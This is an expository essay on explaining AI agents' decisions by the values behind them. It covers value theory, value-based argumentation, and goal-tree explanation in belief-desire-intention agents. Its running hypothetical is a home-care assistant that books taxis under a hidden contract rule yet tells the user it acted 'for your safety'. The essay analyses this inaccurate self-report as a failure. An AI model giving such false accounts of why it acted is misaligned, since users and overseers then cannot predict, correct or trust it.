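# Explaining AI decisions by the values behind them, and the problem of crediting the right value

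## What it means to explain a decision by a value

A value-based explanation explains an action by naming the value or values it served, such as safety, privacy or thrift. People explain themselves this way every day, and researchers who build software agents, programs that choose actions on somebody's behalf, have wanted agents to do the same. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues argued in *No Pizza for You* that an agent facing a moral decision should be able to explain it through the moral values involved, especially when it serves a user whose priorities it has to understand.

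In an imaginary case, a software home-care assistant manages the daily arrangements of an elderly woman who lives alone. One icy morning, it learns that she plans to walk to the library and books her a taxi. When she asks why, it can answer "for your safety" or "for your health". But the taxi costs money, when she also values thrift, and it replaces a walk she chose for herself.

Both answers sound right, since a fall on ice is dangerous and a broken hip is bad for anyone's health. Which one is true depends on how the program decided to book the taxi. Suppose it estimates the risk of a fall and counts that risk under safety, while its entries under health cover only medicines and sleep. Then "for your safety" is true and "for your health" is false. If a second program has no estimate of falls and books taxis in freezing weather because cold air is bad for the woman's lungs, "for your health"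 is the true answer. She would discover the difference on the next cold, dry day, when the first program would let her walk and the second would book another taxi. That taxi would surprise her if she had been told the taxis were for her safety.

Value attribution means crediting a decision to one or more particular values. Misattribution means crediting a value that did not produce the decision, or giving a value the wrong share of the credit. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes something close to this in working systems, where language-model agents operated graphical interfaces under instructions to act on a given value. In some runs, the agent used the language of the value, but its next action followed a generic cue. For example, an agent told to act on "Universalism", a concern for all people and for nature, clicked on discounts. The researchers sorted the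 agents' reasoning into themes by reading it, so the label depends on their judgement of what a universalist would click on, but the mismatch is easy to see.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

A value is a lasting standard of what matters, such as health or freedom, that applies across many situations. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, collect ten definitions and find no agreement on whether a value is a belief, a conception, a principle or a conviction. The definitions agree much more on what values do, which is guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable. One of the ten comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who observed that fairness guides what a person does and is not a goal the person tries to reach.

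*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) defines goals, preferences and norms for software agents in terms that a programmer can use. A goal is a set of states that the agent wants to bring about, and the agent either achieves it or doesn't. Being at the library before it closes is a goal, but safety isn't, because it still matters to the woman after she arrives. A preference is an inclination towards one action over the alternatives, such as her preference for walking over riding. A norm is the behaviour that a group expects, or that most of its members show, such as the custom that carers ask before they change a client's plans.

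Writers use "goal" in different senses. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives, which makes a value one kind of goal. People who build agents mostly use "goal" to mean a state one can reach, and this narrower sense is the useful one for explanations. "To get you to the library before it closes" correctly states the assistant's goal, but it does not explain why the assistant chose the taxi over the walk, because walking would have served that goal too. Citing a preference ("taxis are better than walking on days like this") leaves the same question unanswered. A norm such as "carers do not let clients walk on ice" explains more, because it favours the taxi, but it leaves open whether the custom exists for the client's sake or the insurer's.

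Values are hard to compute with because they are general enough to apply everywhere. To address this, Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, arrange values in a hierarchy, in which broad concepts branch into narrower ones and end in properties that a program can check. Their example is uHelp, an app neighbours use to ask one another for favours. Single mothers who used it understood fairness as balanced give and take, which a program can check by comparing a member's requests with her offers of help. A group of volunteers supporting older people rejected that definition because the people they help mostly ask and seldom offer. They understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. An explanation that cites only "fairness" would therefore mean different things to the two groups.

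Osman and d'Inverno also let one narrow value belong to two broader ones. Equal treatment, for example, comes under both social justice and equality. Avoiding a fall could likewise come under both safety and health. This is one reason both of the assistant's answers sound right, and it suggests that both could be true of the same program.

### Weights

Few decisions involve a single value, so an account of values also needs an account of how much each one counts. A value weight is the importance that a decision-maker gives one value relative to others in a given context. Tzeng and her co-authors store weights as numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Their example is an agent that gives health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. Because the sum is fixed, no value can gain importance unless another loses some. To score an action, the agent multiplies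 each weight by the payoff of the action for that value alone and adds up the results:

f = Σ vᵢ × rᵢ

Here vᵢ is the weight of value i and rᵢ the payoff of the action on value i.

Osman and d'Inverno use a different scale for importance, from −1 to 1, so that an agent can oppose a value as well as support it. Values can also be ranked. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions both weighting and ordering schemes among existing proposals. An ordering that puts safety before thrift is easier for a person to supply than a set of numbers, but it doesn't show how high the fare would have to be before the walk became the better choice.

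A value can have a large weight and still have little influence on a decision. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a value's contribution to an action as depending on both its importance to the person and its relevance to the action. If the city pays for the taxi, thrift has no bearing on the choice, even for a very frugal person. Similarly, in the weighted sum, a value that two options satisfy equally adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot affect the choice, whatever its weight. An assistant that explained every decision by its user's most important value would often name one that made no difference.

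The sum is a model of an agent, and it fits people less well. Schwartz (2022) notes that values rarely have a conscious effect on everyday decisions, and that people become aware of them mainly when an action has conflicting implications for values they cherish. According to *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which applies the same psychology to language models, values influence human behaviour through processes such as selective attention. For example, a person who cares about safety may be quicker to notice the ice.

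### Schwartz's circle of values

Much of the research on values in AI takes its list of values from Schwartz, who derived ten broad values from people's biological needs, the requirements of social interaction, and what groups need to survive. The values form a circle in this order: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition side by side, benevolence (care for the people close to one), and universalism, which borders self-direction.

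In Schwartz's theory, values that lie closer together on the circle have more similar motives, and values further apart have more conflicting ones. Power and achievement are neighbours because success and social standing tend to strengthen each other. Stimulation conflicts with tradition because pursuing novelty undermines old customs. At the broadest level, self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 nations, where people differ a good deal in how important they consider each value but much less in which values go together.

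Security and self-direction oppose each other on Schwartz's circle, and they conflict in the taxi case because the assistant protected the woman by overriding a choice she had made for herself. Schwartz allows that people pursue competing values, but only at different times and through different acts. He also expects security to matter more with age, because a safe and predictable environment becomes more important as strength and quickness decline. This is a hypothesis about averages across age groups, so it doesn't justify designing an assistant to weight security heavily for every elderly user, including this woman, who had put on her boots to walk.

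The circle is less help in choosing between "for your safety" and "for your health". The original theory included health in security, so under that theory the two answers name the same value. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, reexamined the data and found that the questionnaire items on health clustered with neither personal nor societal security. The health item in the older questionnaire lay in a region far from security in 45% of 255 samples. They concluded that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures, and left it off their revised list of 19. Neither list has thrift as a separate value, which is a practical argument for Osman and d'Inverno's approach of collecting values from the people a system serves instead of starting from a fixed set.

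Schwartz and colleagues also argue that values form a continuum, like colours, and that researchers choose where to divide it. That choice affects which explanation is correct. They cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all. Saying that respondents held this belief "because of security" would have identified the right broad value but misled readers about the motive, because that value also covers personal safety.

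Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, regard Schwartz's theory as a good starting point but usually too abstract to link values directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory as good for the community and another opposes it as bad for the community, so both appeal to the same value. The assistant could likewise have said "for your health" if it had let the woman walk, since walking is exercise.

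### Explaining by input features and by rules

Most familiar techniques for explaining AI decisions do not involve values. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near one prediction with a simpler model that a person can read. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction.

In the taxi example, either method might list the temperature, the woman's age and the length of the walk, with the temperature first. That list could be entirely accurate and still fit both of the programs described above, because freezing air affects both the one that estimates falls and the one that protects her lungs. Conversely, "for your safety" names a value without showing whether the program responded to the ice, her age or a fall last winter.

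A rule connects conditions with an action, such as "if the pavement is icy and the user is over 75, book a taxi." Some agents learn such rules from experience. In the simulation by Tzeng and colleagues, an agent can justify not wearing a mask by a rule that applies when there is no risk of infection and the agent is meeting a colleague. Rules are comparatively easy to verify, since a log can show whether the conditions held and whether the rule applied. But a rule doesn't include the reason for having it. Tzeng and Dignum mention a rule that forbids doctors to pass on medical records without the patient's consent, which reflects the value of privacy. A program could follow that rule without representing privacy at all. Adding "to protect your privacy" to the rule tells the patient more, but it makes a further claim about purpose, which the log alone cannot confirm.

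### Two claims about value-based explanations

Tzeng and Dignum write that when a system takes differences between individuals into account, value-based explanations justify a decision more effectively because they connect values to the reasoning behind it. Justifying a decision means showing that it was acceptable, which is different from reporting what caused it. Tzeng and Dignum also warn that because values are interdependent, explanations can "incorrectly attribute decisions to specific values". They want explanations to include the trade-off that the system made, which for the taxi would mean something like "for your safety, although it costs you the fare".

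They cite two works for the claim about justification. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, generates explanations from an agent's tree of goals and evaluates them in surveys of human participants. A later survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, again found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included the agent's "valuings", its preferences among options. The second work they cite is the mask simulation, in which the listeners are themselves software agents. Dignum co-wrote *Why Bad Coffee?* and Tzeng co-wrote the simulation, so the support comes from their own earlier work. That support concerns how listeners receive an explanation, and they can receive one well even when it credits the wrong value.

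The warning about crediting the wrong value has less support. Tzeng and Dignum cite no study for it, give no example and don't measure how often the error happens. They observe, when discussing how to identify values, that different values can lead to the same behaviour, but this is the closest they come to a mechanism. The invented taxi case shows that such an error is possible, but not that it is common.

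## Why naming a value can justify a decision

When the home-care assistant answers "for your safety", it gives only the end of an argument. It leaves out that the pavement is icy, that a taxi avoids the pavement, and that safety this morning means arriving without a fall. The woman can supply those steps herself, so the short answer may be enough. If she disagrees, she needs the whole argument, because she may accept every fact and still reject the taxi. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of AI that represents arguments in a form a program can evaluate, have written that argument out in full.

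### From a goal to a value

Philosophers since Aristotle have studied reasoning that ends in an action instead of a belief. In an example of Anthony Kenny's, a man has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train will get him there, so he decides to catch it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) observe in *Value-based Argumentation* that he could accept both premises and sensibly do something else. He might take an earlier train to be safe, or he might prefer to do something other than go to London. To choose, he has to ask why he wants to be there, and the answer is a value.

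Douglas Walton had already described practical reasoning as an argumentation scheme, a pattern of argument whose conclusion holds unless somebody raises a question that its user cannot answer. Walton's scheme runs from a goal to an action, and one of its questions is whether there are other ways to reach the goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that if there are, the scheme gives no ground for calling any of them better. Their own scheme therefore goes one step beyond the goal:

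*In circumstances R, do action A to reach new circumstances S; S realises goal G, and G promotes value V.*

In the taxi case, R is an icy morning when the woman plans to walk to the library, and A is booking the taxi. S is everything that is true afterwards, including the fare she has paid. G is the part of S that was the assistant's goal, her arrival without a fall, and V is safety.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that can defeat such an argument. They fall into six groups according to what they challenge.

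| Target | Critical questions | An objection to the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances (R) | Are they true? Are they possible? | The council gritted the pavement at dawn. |
| The step from A to S | Is the action possible? Are the consequences possible, and will they follow? Could other people's actions lead somewhere else? | The driver may take another customer first. |
| The step from S to G | Will the action achieve the goal? Can anything achieve it? | The taxi stops across the road, so she has to cross the ice anyway. |
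| The step from G to V | Does the goal realise the value? Is the value legitimate? | The assistant cites "efficiency", which she does not recognise as a value in her own life. |
| The choice of A | Would another action have the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? | Ice grips for her boots would also prevent a fall. |
| Other effects of A | Does it harm this value or another one? Does it promote another value, or rule out an action that would? | She pays a fare and loses her walk. |

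She can settle whether the pavement is icy by looking out of the window, but she and the assistant can agree on the exact fare and still disagree about whether safety is worth the money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain the difference with the philosopher John Searle's idea of "direction of fit". Beliefs have to fit the one world that exists, so enough information should resolve a disagreement about facts. But people act to make the world fit what they want, and perfectly informed, rational people can want different things.

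Whether the action promotes another value is an odd question to have on the list. If the taxi is good for the woman's health as well as her safety, she has one more reason to take it. But there are then two sound arguments for taking the taxi. Their soundness doesn't show which one the assistant used, and none of the seventeen questions covers this.

To build these arguments, a program needs a diagram of the possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon label each action in the diagram by whether it promotes (+), demotes (−) or doesn't change (=) each value. They demonstrate this on the puzzle of a farmer who has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without leaving the chicken alone with either of the others. Their farmer cares most about keeping his possessions, then about making progress, and least about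 the company of his dog. Once he has taken the chicken across and rowed back, he can fetch either the seeds or the dog. Both trips count as progress, so he takes the dog, for company. "To make progress" justifies that trip, but only company, the value he ranks lowest, explains why he took the dog rather than the seeds.

### Audiences that rank values

When the argument from safety and the argument from thrift are both sound, someone has to decide which prevails. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) models this as a choice by an audience, a term borrowed from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. For example, people who want higher taxes to promote equality and people who want lower taxes to promote enterprise can agree that each policy would work and that both aims are good, but disagree about which aim matters more.

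Bench-Capon starts from a framework by P. M. Dung that contains only arguments and attacks between them. An attack always succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker, which is too strict for practical matters. For example, if Sarah buys a new car, she can't afford her holiday. That is an argument against the holiday, but she can ignore it if she prefers the holiday to the car.

A value-based argumentation framework therefore has five parts:

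⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

AR is a finite set of arguments, and "attacks" lists which of them attack which. V is a set of values, val assigns one value to each argument, and P is a set of audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own order. Argument X defeats argument Y for audience a under this condition:

defeatsₐ(X, Y) if and only if X attacks Y and a does not rank val(Y) above val(X)

An attack thus fails when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It otherwise succeeds, including when both arguments have the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. Once the failed attacks are gone, Dung's method can find the largest set of arguments that an audience can accept together and defend against every remaining attack. Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one such set, as long as no loop of attacks has only arguments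 with the same value.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however it ranks the values, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. Testing whether an argument is objectively acceptable can mean checking every possible ranking. Two values can be ranked in only two ways, but Schwartz's ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million. Bench-Capon expects the number of values to stay small in practice and thinks two are enough for many disputes.

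The framework allows only one value per argument. This is a limitation for the taxi, where a single argument might be based on both safety and health. *Preference Based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values* generalises the framework to remove this restriction.

### The diabetic and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal theory. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that was not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he gets to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is not home, and he uses some of her insulin. The dispute is whether he was justified and whether he has to compensate her.

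The legal theorist Jules Coleman's version has three arguments. The life argument is that people may use someone else's property to save their own lives. The property argument attacks it on the ground that Hal infringed Carla's rights. The compensation argument attacks the property argument on the ground that Hal has not infringed Carla's rights if he pays her back. The property and compensation arguments both have property as their value.

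An audience that puts life first dismisses the property argument's attack on the life argument and accepts the compensation argument, which nothing attacks. An audience that puts property first would let the property argument defeat the life argument, but the compensation argument has already defeated the property argument. Both audiences therefore conclude that Hal could take the insulin but has to pay for it. However, only the property-first audience would have blamed him if he had not paid.

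George Christie, another legal theorist, did not want to insist on payment. He added a poverty argument, which holds that nobody should die for being poor. Hal could therefore take the insulin even if he had no money, and he should owe no more if he had money than if he were poor. This argument has life as its value and attacks the compensation argument. The life-first audience now drops the demand for payment. It must also accept the property argument again, because the only argument attacking it has been defeated, but the property argument still cannot defeat an argument based on life. The property-first audience still demands payment.

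Bench-Capon then adds the danger argument that Hal put Carla's life at risk by taking the insulin. This argument rests on the value of life, as the life argument does, so its attack succeeds for both audiences unless another argument defeats it. One reply is that Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly, but this reply appeals to property, so it works only for the audience that puts property first. Surprisingly, only people who rank property above life now accept Hal's plea that he was saving his own life.

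| Arguments so far | Audience that puts life first | Audience that puts property first |
|---|---|---|
| Life, property, compensation | Hal may take the insulin and must pay | Hal may take the insulin and must pay |
| Poverty added | He may take it and need not pay | He may take it and must pay |
| Danger added | He may not take it | He may take it and must pay |
| Carla's ample supply added | He may take it and need not pay | He may take it and must pay |

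The last row depends on how much insulin Carla had. If she had plenty, the danger argument fails for everyone, because Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first. He argues that people may choose between life and property, but that denying a fact is wishful thinking. If the parties disagree about how much insulin she had, their factual claims attack each other, and the life-first audience's verdict depends on which claim it believes.

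Naming a value therefore justifies a decision only to an audience whose ranking of values supports it, and only until somebody produces a better counterargument. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) explains that facts and proofs do not always persuade because a person may accept all the facts and still reject an action that does not support her values. "For your safety" will justify the taxi to the woman if she ranks safety above both thrift and choosing for herself, but not if she would rather risk a fall than have a program change her plans.

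### Programs that argue from values

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) applies formal argumentation to an existing design for a robot that looks after an elderly patient. The robot, called the Value Driven Agent, scores each possible action on seven duties, which serve as its values. They include preventing harm to the patient, doing the patient good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A score of 2 means that the action satisfies a duty well, and −2 that it violates the duty badly. To compare two actions, the robot subtracts one set of scores from the other and checks the differences against a principle, which is a list of ten clauses. Each clause states how much better an action must be on each duty, or how much worse it may be, to count as preferable. A learning program derived the clauses from ethicists' judgements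 about pairs of actions.

In the worked example, the robot has reminded the patient to take a medicine, and the patient has refused. It can warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer at once, or turn to something else. These are its scores for three of the six actions on the duties that separate them:

| Action | Readiness for tasks | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
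|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient rather than notifying the overseer or leaving the patient alone. Warning and notifying differ only in how well they respect the patient's autonomy, so if notifying intruded no more than warning, the robot would have no reason to prefer either. "To respect your autonomy" is therefore the right explanation of why it did not notify the overseer. To explain why it did not leave the patient alone, the robot has to cite the prevention of harm, because leaving the patient alone would have respected autonomy more.

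The original robot could not give either explanation, because it never stated its grounds for a comparison. Liao and colleagues add a layer that turns the comparisons into arguments. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument for it, and each of these actions that loses a comparison with another gets an argument against it. In the example, four of the ten arguments survive the attacks among them: the argument for the warning, and one each against charging the battery, notifying the overseer and looking for another task. The justified action is therefore the warning, which is also what the robot chose.

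The match is only in the action, so the justification can still name the wrong duty. To explain why warning is preferred to notifying, Liao and colleagues cite a clause that requires the better action to be at least as good on every duty, apart from a permitted small loss of readiness. That clause does not require any gain in autonomy, but their published scores also satisfy a different clause that does. A justification based on the clause they cite would be that warning is no worse than notifying, which omits autonomy, the only duty on which the two actions differ.

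*CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment; McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent design in which the explanation is part of the argument. It leaves out goals and uses a graph that runs upwards from features, which a program can observe, to values and then to more abstract values. All paths end in a single "root value", which can stand for one ultimate value, such as utility, or for several values that the designer does not want to break down further. An argument consists of an option, a feature that the option affects, and a path from that feature to the root.

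Their example is a garden sprinkler with two values, functioning and conservation. Functioning depends on whether the garden gets water, and its preferred state is a watered garden. Conservation depends on how much water the sprinkler uses, and its preferred state is no water used. Four arguments are possible, because each of the two actions, turning the sprinkler on and leaving it off, can be judged by either value. By default, functioning ranks above conservation, so the argument for turning the sprinkler on to water the garden defeats the argument for leaving it off to save water, and the sprinkler comes on.

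When it rains, the garden gets water whether or not the sprinkler is on, so functioning no longer favours turning it on. The designers also stop ranking functioning above conservation, since the garden no longer needs that protection. Turning the sprinkler on still has an acceptable argument, because the garden would be wet. But leaving it off has an acceptable argument from both values, so the sprinkler stays off.

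Only conservation distinguishes on from off in that choice. An explanation could also cite functioning, since the garden can be wet in the rain with the sprinkler off, but functioning supports both options equally. Removing the ranking was also necessary. Under the paper's definitions, if functioning had kept its priority, the argument from conservation would still have lost, and the program would have had no ground for choosing between the options. The farmer's lowest value could break a tie by itself, but in CAVA the designer has to make that possible, here by removing the ranking.

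Like Osman and d'Inverno's hierarchy of values, CAVA lets a new context change how important each value is, but it also lets the context add or remove values and features. McKinlay and colleagues present CAVA as a formal design with one small example but no implementation or user trial, so the claim that people can interpret its arguments has not yet been tested.

### Having a reason and acting on it

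The practical reasoning scheme and the argument frameworks deal with considerations that count in favour of an action. Philosophers call these normative reasons and distinguish them from motivating reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes roughly as the reasons for which someone acts. The two can differ, and Donald Davidson based a famous argument on that possibility in 1963.

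Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out Davidson's account of reasons. For Davidson, a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action is of that kind. Somebody turns on a light because she wants to light the room and believes that the switch will do it. She also alerts a burglar, but not intentionally, because she neither wanted to alert him nor knew that she would. Davidson argues that explaining an action takes more than showing that the person's wants and beliefs justify it by making it reasonable, since somebody may have a good reason to do something and then do it for a different one. The explanation must also establish that she acted because of that reason, and Davidson saw no real alternative to understanding this "because" as cause and effect.

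Suppose the assistant has an accurate estimate of the woman's risk of falling and gives safety a large weight. After signing a contract with a taxi firm, its maker also added a rule that books a taxi for every trip of more than half a mile, before the program compares any options. The argument from safety is sound at every step, and if the woman ranks safety first, the assistant can answer all seventeen critical questions to her satisfaction. But "I booked it for your safety" is still false, because the program never used its estimate of her risk.

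Philosophers dispute Davidson's conclusion that reasons are causes more than the underlying distinction between having a reason and acting on it. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, we can't explain why an agent acts on one reason and not another without the idea that some reasons motivate more strongly. People who deny that reasons are causes can use that idea too, so the distinction may survive even if Davidson's account of it fails.

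Causation by a reason is not sufficient for acting intentionally either, and in 1963 Davidson claimed only that it is necessary. His later paper *Freedom to Act* describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a companion on his rope. The thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish causes the fall, but he does not let go on purpose. Software can fail in a similar way. On an icy day, the assistant's risk calculation might take so long that the program times out and books its default, which happens to be a taxi. The calculation would have helped cause the booking, and the log would show that it ran, but the assistant would not have booked the taxi for the sake of safety.

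### Whether good reasons are enough

Someone who thinks that a sound justification is enough can point to the courts. Bench-Capon requires a judge's preference for one side's argument to be rational, "or at least capable of rationalization". The parties can examine the argument in the judgment, whatever first inclined the judge towards it. A judgment that began as a hunch is still sound if the judge then found a sound argument for it. Similarly, whether Hal owes Carla anything for taking something of hers depends on her rights, his need and perhaps his means, not on whether he also enjoyed taking it. Motives are also hard to establish, even for the person who has them, whereas anybody can put the critical questions to a stated argument.

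This view also suits the original purpose of value-based argumentation, which was persuasion. The listener's ranking of values decides which arguments succeed, so, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon note, persuaders may be unable to use the arguments that convinced them. Liao and colleagues cite an experimental finding that justification changes users' attitudes towards a system more than other types of explanation do. This makes misattribution more worrying, because the woman might trust the assistant that has the taxi contract as readily as one that calculates her risk of falling.

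The argument for requiring the operative reason, the one that actually moved the agent, is that the user will keep using the assistant after this taxi ride. Being right this morning gives her no reason to rely on it tomorrow. If the assistant books taxis to keep her safe, she can expect one whenever the pavement is icy and none on a dry day in June. If it books them because of the contract, she will pay for a taxi to the library in June and get none for a short walk on ice.

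Accountability raises the same problem. If her daughter thinks there are too many taxis and has wrongly been told that they are for safety, she will turn down the weight on safety. The taxis will keep coming, and her mother will be less safe if the assistant also uses that weight to decide when to send for help. McKinlay and colleagues argue more generally that people need to assess both which values a system contains and how it has used them in reasoning before they can assess its alignment or make claims about its safety.

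The comparison with courts only partly holds, because a judgment becomes a precedent. The reasons a judge publishes constrain later cases even if the judge decided for other reasons, so lawyers can use them to predict what courts will do. The assistant, however, will keep applying its contract rule whatever reason it gave the woman. A good justification can be enough when people are judging a single decision on its merits, or when the stated reason will bind later decisions. But a person who has to rely on a program's future choices needs to know what produced its past ones.

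A designer who cannot establish why a program made a decision can still ensure that its statements are accurate. The woman can check "A taxi is safer than walking today" without knowing anything about the software, because the claim is about taxis and ice. "I booked the taxi for your safety" is a claim about why the program acted, so it needs evidence from the program.

That evidence may not point to a single value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises Davidson's view that people have many reasons for what they do, but only one of them is the reason they acted. This fits the assistant with the taxi contract, where one rule determined the booking and nothing else affected it. It fits less well with an assistant that adds up weighted payoffs for safety, health and thrift, because each value changes the total and several may have produced the decision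 together, to different degrees.

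## Generating an explanation from an agent's goals and preferences

When an assistant adds up payoffs for safety, health and thrift, its designer has to work out afterwards which of them produced the decision. This is easier if the program stores its goals, its options and its preferences among them, because a second program can then build an explanation from that record. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are an established design of this kind. The agent's beliefs are what it currently holds to be true, such as that the pavement is icy. Its desires are the goals it is pursuing, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. A programmer writes the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a body of steps, and a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan.

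Winikoff and colleagues chose this design because people already explain one another's behaviour in similar terms, so the concepts in the explanation should be familiar. They cite experiments in which people used the same concepts to explain what robots did.

### Malle's three kinds of reason

The parts of the explanation come from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain behaviour. According to Knobe and Malle, people mostly explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which somebody acted. Other facts about a person, such as a personality trait ("she is a cautious woman") or a bodily state ("she was tired"), can explain behaviour without being reasons.

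Suppose a neighbour asks the woman why she took a taxi to the library. "The pavement was icy" gives a belief, and "I wanted to get to the library" gives a desire. "I hate walking on ice" gives a valuing, because it expresses dislike of an action. A valuing is narrower than a value such as safety, which matters to her in many activities, not just walking on ice. The dislike alone also doesn't show which value is behind it, since she might hate walking on ice because she could fall or because it is slow.

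In an agent program, a valuing is a preference among options, and it must be linked to something more general before it can support a value-based explanation. Cranefield and colleagues had already built such a link for a robot that orders meals for an elderly user. They connect broad values, such as self-enhancement, to concrete ones, such as ensuring the user's health, and connect those to goals, such as serving a healthy meal. The robot can choose toast, a frozen meal or pizza, and the plans include numbers for their effects on the concrete values. For instance, ordering from a cheap but less sustainable pizza chain adds 20 to the satisfaction of the user's desires.

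The robot chooses by a weighted sum whose weights change over time. Each value has a target level of satisfaction and a current level, which decays if nothing promotes the value for some time. The gap between the two levels, together with the value's relevance to the current goal, determines how important the value is now. The robot might therefore serve the frozen meal for health on Monday and pizza for enjoyment on Friday, even though the user's values have not changed. An explanation that always cited the user's long-term priorities would be wrong on one of those days.

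To reflect what psychologists have observed in people, Cranefield and colleagues require that conflicting values are never both important at the same time. This makes it easier to say which value a plan served, but the woman on the icy morning wouldn't meet the requirement if her safety and independence were both important to her.

### Three ways to get coffee

Winikoff and colleagues also annotate plans with their effects, but they describe those effects in words rather than the numbers used for the meal robot. In their running example, an academic called Jo is visiting colleagues at another university and wants coffee. He can get a free "coffee-like" drink from a kitchen machine that needs a staff card, use the pod machine in his colleague Ann's office, or go to a coffee shop a few buildings away.

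| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None | From Jo to the kitchen |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Good | None | From Jo to the office |
| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High | From Jo to the shop |

Jo cares most about quality, then about saving money, and least about how far he has to go.

The plans form a goal tree. The goal of getting coffee is at the top and branches into the three options. It is an OR node because the agent has to carry out only one branch. Each option is a sequence of steps that the agent must complete in order. The steps for the shop are going there, paying and getting the coffee. A step can be a goal with its own branches. For example, the kitchen option starts with getting a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. The leaves of the tree are actions,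 which have preconditions (what must be true before the action) and postconditions (what the action makes true). Being at the shop is a postcondition of going there and a precondition of getting coffee there.

### Collecting the reasons

The explanation function takes a question of the form "why did you do A?", the goal tree, and a trace, which is a log of the actions the agent performed. It returns a set of explanatory factors. If A is not in the trace, the question makes no sense, so the function returns a special symbol to indicate this. Otherwise, it works down the tree from the top.

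At an action, the procedure collects the preconditions, since the agent could not have acted without them. If a goal has several parts, the procedure examines only those in which something happened before A, the action being explained, because later events cannot have influenced A. At an OR node, it collects the condition of the option the agent chose, the failed conditions of the unavailable options, and the agent's preference for the chosen option over every other available one.

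The function then adds factors from outside that search. A link means that the agent performed one action to make a later one possible. A desire is a goal above the action in the tree, but the function leaves out goals at OR nodes, because "I wanted coffee from the shop" already includes "I wanted coffee" and is more specific. If the agent tried another option and failed, the explanation includes the failure. If Jo had walked to Ann's office and found that she had just left for a meeting, that would be part of the reason he went to the shop.

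Suppose that Jo has money and could get a staff card, but Ann is out, and he goes to the shop. "Why did you go to the shop?" then produces these factors:

| Kind of factor | What the function finds |
|---|---|
| Belief | I had money. |
| Belief | Ann was not in her office. |
| Valuing | I preferred the shop's coffee, cost and distance, taken together, to the kitchen's. |
| Link | I had to be at the shop to get coffee there. |
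| Desire | I wanted coffee from the shop. |

The valuing compares the shop only with the kitchen because Ann's absence had already ruled out her machine, so no preference was needed to explain why Jo didn't use it. If Ann had been in, the explanation would not list her absence, and the valuing would be that Jo preferred the shop to both alternatives. A programmer who overlooked this distinction might wrongly conclude that Jo passed over Ann's machine because of quality.

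However, the function infers the preference from the choice. If the agent did not take an available option, the function reports that the agent preferred the one it took. This is correct only if the agent chose by comparing its preferences. Cranefield and colleagues note that programmers sometimes rank plans just by their order in a file. An agent that went to the shop because the shop's plan came first would report a preference that played no part in the decision. The assistant with the taxi contract would make the same mistake if its programmer presented the contract rule as an ordinary choice between a taxi and a walk.

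*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) adds a type of node that removes this error. At such a node, the agent considers options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds. The explanation for that choice includes the conditions that failed for earlier options but no valuings. If the taxi rule were the first option at such a node, with "the trip is longer than half a mile" as its condition, the woman would get that condition as the explanation, with no mention of safety. But the programmer still has to give the node the right type, and the explanation function cannot check whether the type is right.

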